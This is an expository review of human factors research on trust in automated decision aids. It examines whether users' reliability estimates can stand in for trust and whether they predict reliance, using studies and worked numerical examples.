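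The wording of the questions could explain this. Sanchez asked how much participants "do" trust the system but how reliable it "was", and the correct answer to the second question was 95.4% regardless of when the errors occurred. Someone who had seen half an hour of perfect performance followed by 11 errors in 120 periods could reasonably conclude that the system had developed a fault. They should then trust it less but still give the same estimate of its past reliability. A question about the probability that the next output will be correct, like the one in the maritime experiments, might therefore be a better proxy for current trust than a question about the past.

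Trust also depends on how the aid's advice affects the user's answer. In the picture task, the aid's errors lowered trust by an average of 5.0 points when participants had given up a correct answer to follow it, but by 3.7 points when they had kept their correct answer. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points if it led participants to correct a wrong answer, and by 1.2 points if they had already been right. Someone who only counted the aid's successes and failures would have changed their trust by the same amount in both cases of each comparison.

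*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* treats these differences as biases. That seems right for a belief about how often the aid is correct, but less so for trust, because an aid that corrects mistakes is more helpful than one that confirms what the user already knows. The comparison after errors is also problematic because participants chose whether to follow the aid, and they may have followed it when they already trusted it more and so had more trust to lose. The researchers did not ask for reliability estimates, which might have shown the same pattern.

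In the driving study, trust was strongly related to whether pedestrians were present. Pedestrians make an intersection riskier without changing how well the car brakes. Liu and colleagues' eight routes included eight bad stops with pedestrians and eight without, so pedestrians were not just a sign of bad driving. Participants also rated reliability, so the data could show whether pedestrians affected those ratings too. If pedestrians affected only trust, a reliability rating would miss the influence of risk, which is central to Lee and See's definition of trust.

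An aid's design can also affect trust independently of its reliability. Gegoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated swarm of vehicles, in which people trusted the automation more when it showed its reasoning, whether it was 70% or 90% reliable. As with explanations of why an aid makes errors, a higher trust rating could mean that people thought the aid was right more often, or that they liked seeing how it worked. Researchers can tell which only by separately asking people to estimate the aid's reliability.

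In *Trust with Increasing and Decreasing Reliability*, Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) found that trust fell among people whose aid started at 50% reliability and then improved. If these people noticed the improvement but still didn't trust the aid, their reliability ratings would have risen while their trust fell, making the ratings a badly misleading proxy for trust. If they didn't notice it, their reliability ratings would have fallen along with their trust and been a good proxy for it, even though the aid had actually become more reliable.

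A reliability rating can stand in for a measure of trust only if trust agrees with perceived reliability. People can misjudge how reliable an aid is, so a mismatch between trust and actual reliability is not by itself evidence against using the rating as a proxy. The performance feedback experiment described earlier collected only trust ratings, so it can't show how good a proxy the reliability rating is.

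### What does a reliability question leave out?

Trust questionnaires cover many things that can't be expressed as a percentage. According to Oduor, Jian and colleagues developed theirs by collecting words that people associate with trust and distrust, having people rate how closely each word related to these ideas, and then having them compare words in pairs. Only one of the 12 resulting statements is that the aid is reliable. Others concern deception, suspicion, harm, integrity, and the user's familiarity with the aid.

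The table lists some of the topics that the three questionnaires cover, with invented examples of how two equally reliable aids could differ.

| Topic | Questionnaire | How equally reliable aids could differ |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Muir and Moray | One fails only in fog, the other at random |
| Ability to cope with new situations | Muir and Moray | Engineers have tested only one of them in winter |
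| Harmful outcomes | Jian and colleagues | One aid's errors waste a minute, the other's cause collisions |
| Deception | Jian and colleagues | One recommends its manufacturer's products |
| Understandability | Madsen and Gregor | Only one shows how it arrived at its advice |
| Personal attachment | Madsen and Gregor | The user has worked with one of them for years |

Researchers who study explanations, risk, or the motives behind a system therefore need to measure trust itself. On these topics, a reliability estimate is also most likely to give the false impression that nothing has changed.

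Still, people's answers to the other items may depend on how reliable they think the aid is. In the picture task, scores on the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues were 14 points higher with the 90% aid than with the 70% aid. Moving from the lowest to the highest answer on the single item about reliability would add only 8 points. Answers to other items must have changed too, although the better aid was no more honest. People who have seen an aid make fewer errors seem to think better of it in general.

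This supports the proxy, but it also casts doubt on the questionnaires used to judge it, so a disagreement between a questionnaire and a reliability estimate could be due to a flaw in either. It isn't clear what it would mean for a picture recognition program to behave "in an underhanded manner", and participants who have to answer anyway may fall back on their overall impression. The item about familiarity has a different problem, because people become more familiar with a bad aid as well as with a good one.

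A single trust rating avoids questionnaire items that don't fit the aid. An experimenter who already asks for a reliability estimate after each of 100 trials could also ask for a trust rating after every tenth trial. Each person would give only ten extra answers, and the experimenter could then check whether the two ratings correlate in that task.

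## Does perceived reliability predict how people use the aid?

Perceived reliability seems to be a weak predictor of use on its own. It predicts use better when researchers compare it with people's estimates of their own accuracy, because someone deciding whether to take advice has to choose between the aid's answer and their own. Part of the evidence is indirect, since many of the studies used trust ratings, which agree only roughly with reliability estimates.

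### When should a user take the advice?

A user who only wants to be right should take the aid's answer if they think the aid is more accurate than they are. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) calls this strategy "best decides". Dzindolet and colleagues used the same comparison to define misuse as trusting an aid that is less accurate than its user, and disuse as distrusting one that is more accurate.

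Suppose a user is right 70% of the time and knows it, the aid is right 90% of the time, and nothing about a case shows which of them to believe. If the user thinks the aid is right 75% of the time, they always accept its advice and are right 90% of the time, despite underestimating the aid by 15 points. If they think it is right 65% of the time, they keep their own answers and are right 70% of the time. Underestimating the aid by another 10 points can therefore lower the user's accuracy by 20 points, or by less if they still take some of the advice.

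The table shows what an underestimate of 15 points costs the same user with aids of different quality.

| Actual reliability | User's estimate | What the user does | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | Accepts | 0 |
| 90% | 75% | Accepts | 0 |
| 80% | 65% | Rejects | 10 points |
| 75% | 60% | Rejects | 5 points |
| 60% | 45% | Rejects, correctly | 0 |

Misjudging an aid's reliability does harm only if it makes the user wrong about whether the aid is more accurate than they are. The loss is then the difference between the aid's actual accuracy and the user's. If users judge their own accuracy correctly, the loss can't be larger than their error in estimating the aid's reliability, because an error smaller than that difference would not have changed which they thought was more accurate.

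Users' errors about their own accuracy matter just as much as their errors about the aid. If the user in the example believes they are right 80% of the time, an estimate of 75% for the aid now leads them to reject its advice. They lose 20 points of accuracy, although they underestimated the aid by only 15. This is a realistic worry, because the face-matching experiment described earlier found that people judge their own accuracy poorly.

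The same rule applies when the user answers first and then sees the aid's answer, as in the maritime experiments. If the aid's and the user's errors are independent, only the aid is right in 27% of cases (0.9 × 0.3) and only the user is right in 7% (0.7 × 0.1), so the user should side with the aid when their answers differ. The two percentages are equal only when the aid and the user are equally accurate.

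Most users know which cases they find easier, as well as their average accuracy. Suppose the same user is right on 95% of easy cases and 45% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, while the aid is right on 90% of both. The best policy is to answer the easy cases alone and accept advice on the hard ones, which gives 92.5% correct answers. A user who thinks the aid is 65% reliable would still follow this policy, because 65% is between 45% and 95%. The underestimate that lowered accuracy by 20 points in the first example therefore has no effect on accuracy here.

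The rule also shows why no single level of reliability makes an aid worth having. According to Schuler, Wickens and Dixon derived their 70% threshold for a worthwhile aid from a regression on 35 data points from 20 studies, in which reliability explained 41% of the variation in how much the aid helped. The threshold is therefore an average over many tasks. An aid that is right 60% of the time could help someone who is right only half the time without it, if they know when to use it.

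### Do well-calibrated users perform better?

Merritt and colleagues examined how the calibration of people's trust relates to their performance with an aid. One of their measures was sensitivity, which is how much a user's trust responds to changes in reliability. The decision rule gives reasons to doubt that more sensitive users perform better.

Suppose an aid's reliability alternates between 75% and 95%, and two users are each right 70% of the time without it. One notices every change, and the other estimates 85% throughout. Both should always accept the advice, which will make them right 85% of the time. Noticing the changes helps only if the aid is sometimes less accurate than the user. If its reliability alternated between 55% and 95%, as in one of the maritime experiments, the first user could ignore it in the bad phases and be right 82.5% of the time, compared with 75% for the second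 user, who would still always accept the advice.

Calibration at a single moment can be just as uninformative. If an aid is 90% reliable, two users who estimate its reliability at 71% and 69% are almost equally badly calibrated. But if both are right 70% of the time alone and rely on whichever they believe is more accurate, the aid or themselves, the first follows the aid and scores 90%, while the second ignores it and scores 70%. A researcher could therefore find very little correlation between the size of people's estimation errors and their performance, even if everyone acts on their estimates.

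### Accepting advice in the maritime experiments

The maritime experiments provide the most direct evidence, because students rated both the aid and themselves. In both papers, Hutchinson and colleagues found that students accepted more advice when they rated the aid as more reliable than themselves, as the decision rule predicts.

The estimates alone were a poorer guide to how often students accepted the aid's advice. In the first experiment, among students who began with a 60% reliable aid, the acceptance rate followed the aid's true reliability more closely than their estimates did. In the later experiments, a phase of low reliability made the estimates and the acceptance rate diverge. The aid's actual reliability might therefore have predicted these students' acceptance rates better than their estimates did.

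Behaviour followed the aid's actual reliability more closely than belief did, perhaps because people can judge a particular piece of advice without having an accurate opinion of the aid in general. The students had rules for classifying vessels, so they had some chance of noticing when the aid gave a wrong answer.

Agreement between the user and the aid would have a similar effect. Imagine a student who is right 70% of the time and accepts a recommendation only when it matches the answer they have already given. If there are six types of vessel, the student's and the aid's errors are independent, and wrong answers are spread evenly, the student will accept 44% of recommendations from a 60% reliable aid and 64% from a 90% reliable one, despite never following the aid against their own judgement. Researchers can remove this effect by counting only the trials on which the aid and the user disagree.

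Acceptance can also change while reliability stays constant. Schuler notes that the students whose aid was right 75% of the time throughout accepted more of its advice as the session went on.

### Trust compared with self-confidence

Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, studied whether people switch an aid on at all. Her participants rated trust rather than reliability, but the comparison with self-confidence works the same way.

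In her first experiment, 155 students ran a simulated warehouse. They had to dispatch each truck within three seconds of its filling up while matching package codes. An aid that flashed "DISPATCH" over full trucks made two errors in 15 trials. After practising with and without the aid, students twice chose whether to have it on for the next block, once when the codes were easy to match and once when they were hard.

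Students who never switched the aid on trusted it less than the others, but trust didn't distinguish those who used it once from those who used it twice. Self-confidence distinguished all three groups, as did the gap between self-confidence and trust. Self-confidence was lowest among the students who used the aid both times. Making the codes harder had no significant effect on use, even though students dispatched fewer trucks on time. Their self-confidence had hardly changed, so they saw no more reason than before to want help.

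The students did not follow the decision rule literally. On a ten-point scale, their average self-confidence was about one point higher than their average trust, yet they switched the aid on more than half the time. A point on the trust scale may not equal a point on the self-confidence scale, so equal ratings have no special meaning. Asking people to estimate the aid's accuracy and their own as percentages would avoid this problem. The aid could also be useful to students who thought they were better than it at spotting full trucks, because it let them look at the packages.

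For the other two experiments, Patton recruited people online to find a hostile ship among several others and say whether it was hunting their own ship or copying its movements. An aid highlighted suspicious ships. In the second experiment, people were right 26% of the time without the aid and 43% with it. Their accuracy without it had almost no correlation (0.007) with how often they switched it on. Some people kept refusing the aid although they were doing very badly without it.

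The third experiment gives the clearest picture, because its 86 participants rated trust and self-confidence at different levels of difficulty.

| Number of ships | Average trust | Average self-confidence | Aid switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 45% |
| 15 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 78% |
| 28 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 83% |

As the number of ships rose from 2 to 28, use of the aid nearly doubled but trust barely changed, so a rating of the aid alone would have been almost no help in predicting the increase. Across all blocks, use correlated at 0.12 with trust, −0.28 with self-confidence, and 0.32 with the difference between them. Patton also asked people directly whether the automation was better at the task than they were, but their answers predicted use less well (0.24) than the difference did.

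These correlations would be well below 1 even if everyone followed the rule. Suppose trust and self-confidence are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, and each person uses the aid exactly when trust is higher. The correlation between use and the difference would be √(2/π), or about 0.80, because a yes-or-no choice doesn't reflect the size of the difference. The correlation between use and trust alone would be 0.80/√2, or about 0.56. Patton's figures of 0.32 and 0.12 are much lower, so either the ratings are noisy or other things influence the choice. The number of ships was one such influence, since it still predicted use when she controlled for self-confidence.

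People's choices could also have influenced their ratings, so the correlation may overstate how well ratings predict choices. Patton asked for the ratings after people had chosen, to avoid drawing attention to trust beforehand. Someone who has just worked without the aid may rate their own ability more highly to justify that decision.

Patton also reviewed other researchers' correlations between trust and use, which ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and averaged about 0.15 (0.13 or 0.11 in other parts of her dissertation). Even 0.15 would mean that trust explains only about 2% of the differences in use. The highest correlation came from an experiment with six people, so it is weak evidence. In most experiments of this kind, everyone in a condition works with an equally reliable aid, so trust varies less and can explain less of the differences in use. When researchers varied reliability, trust and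 use tended to rise together.

How closely people watch an aid may reveal more about their trust. Patton reports an average correlation of −0.31 between trust and monitoring, as measured by eye movements, so people who trust an aid more tend to look at it less. However, the correlations behind this average come from only 41 people.

### All-or-nothing use and probability matching

Under the decision rule, a user who can't tell good advice from bad should accept all of it or none of it. A common alternative is probability matching, in which people follow an aid about as often as they think it is right. Someone who believes an aid is 75% reliable accepts its advice 75% of the time.

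Matching wastes some good advice but limits the damage from a wrong estimate of the aid's reliability. The table uses the earlier example of a user who is right 70% of the time and has a 90% reliable aid. A user who matches accepts a random share of the advice equal to their estimate and otherwise gives their own answer.

| Estimate of the aid's reliability | Accuracy with all-or-nothing use | Accuracy with matching |
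|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 88% |
| 75% | 90% | 85% |
| 65% | 70% | 83% |

Accuracy falls by one point for every five points of underestimation if people use matching, but with all-or-nothing use it doesn't change until the estimate drops below 70%, then falls by 20 points at once. What a researcher can predict from people's estimates therefore depends on which strategy they follow.

In group averages, people often appear to match their use of an aid to its reliability. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang gave 41 students 100 trials of a drone task like the one used by Du and colleagues. The aid's alarms were right 70% of the time and its "safe" messages 84% of the time, but the students did not know these figures. Between the first and the last 25 trials, the share of alarms they followed without checking the photographs rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of "safe" messages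 they followed without checking rose from 44% to 65%. Both averages moved towards the aid's actual reliability.

The average of 54% for alarms describes very few of the students. By the last 25 trials, 31 of the 41 students followed either more than 90% or less than 10% of alarms without checking, split almost evenly between the two extremes. For "safe" messages, 20 followed nearly all and 6 followed almost none.

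A group's average rate of following an aid's alarms can equal the aid's reliability even if no individual user's rate does. Suppose each of 100 users follows the alarms only if at least a certain percentage of them are right, and these minimums are spread evenly from 1% to 100%. If 70% of the alarms are right, 70 users follow all of them and 30 follow none, so the group follows 70% of alarms on average.

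This matters for interpreting Schuler's meta-analysis of how reliability affects use. The share of alarms people followed without checking rose with the share of alarms that were right, with a slope of 0.74. For messages that all was well, the slope was 0.89. People also checked less when the aid was better, with slopes of −0.52 for alarms and −0.90 for silences, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. A slope of 1 could come from people perfectly matching their use to the aid's reliability, or from a group like the 100 all-or-nothing users above.

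Actual reliability therefore predicts well how a group will use an aid, at least when researchers treat alarms and silences separately. This doesn't show that people in the group estimated the reliability correctly, or what any one of them will do. Asking each person for a single estimate wouldn't answer these questions either, because the correct overall figure in Schuler and Yang's experiment was 80%, and neither alarms nor silences were 80% reliable.

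### Pilots and weather forecasts

Two recent works reach different conclusions about how closely use follows reliability. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a study of 17 US Army aviators in a flight-like simulation. The aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time. They could hand any of these tasks to automation on their own initiative or when a message suggested it. The automation was 70% reliable in two five-minute trials and 90% in two others.

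Before the trials, the aviators completed a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each trial they filled in the trust questionnaire by Jian and colleagues. Neither the scores nor the automation's reliability significantly predicted how long they kept it on. The task mattered more. Aviators handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a suggestion to switch the automation on when their workload was high.

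Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between belief and behaviour, but their experiment is too small to show how large it is. With 17 participants, the correlation between each person's average trust and their use of automation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.15, as in Patton's review, an experiment this size would nearly always miss it. The aviators also may not have noticed the difference between 70% and 90% reliability in five busy minutes, and the experiment can't rule this out because they gave no estimates of reliability.

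In Short's school-closing experiments, by contrast, reliability did affect use. Participants (208 in the first experiment and 163 in the second) had a snowfall forecast that was either 70% or 90% reliable, and some also saw the data behind it. The forecast's errors came from unpredictable weather in the first experiment and faulty calculations in the second. Higher reliability increased trust, use of the forecast, and the accuracy of people's decisions. Still, people tended to depend on the highly reliable forecast less than they should have.

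The size of the experiments could explain part of the contrast with the aviators, and so could the tasks. Someone deciding about a school has only one question to answer and can pay attention to the forecast's record. An aviator with four tasks may hand one over because they are too busy to do it themselves, whatever they think of the automation. Short cites a 2025 study by Ku and colleagues that fits this explanation, since trust predicted use better when workload was low.

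People's use of an aid can also depend on the stakes, not just on how reliable they think it is. The decision rule assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, but a head teacher may think it much worse to open a school in a snowstorm than to close it needlessly. They might close it despite a forecast of five inches that they think is probably right. An observer who counted this as rejecting the forecast would wrongly conclude that the head teacher thought it unreliable.

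### Forecasting use from a rating

To forecast whether people will take an aid's advice, a researcher should ask them, before they choose, what percentage of the time they think the aid is right and what percentage of the time they think they are right themselves. If some cases are much harder than others, the researcher should ask separately about easy and hard cases. The forecast will work best when people have enough time to choose freely and both kinds of mistake are about equally bad.

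Even then, its accuracy depends on how far apart the two ratings are. In the maritime experiments, students' ratings of the aid varied around their underlying beliefs with a standard deviation of about 14 points. If ratings of one's own accuracy are equally noisy, the difference between the two ratings has a standard deviation of 14 × √2, or about 20 points. Suppose someone rates the aid at 90% and themselves at 70%. If the noise is normally distributed and we ignore any other information about them, the chance that they really believe the aid is better is about 84%. If they rate the aid at 75% instead, the chance is only 60%.

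If the noise is independent from one rating to the next, asking for each kind of rating nine times and averaging the answers reduces the scatter to a third and raises the chance in the second case to about 78%.
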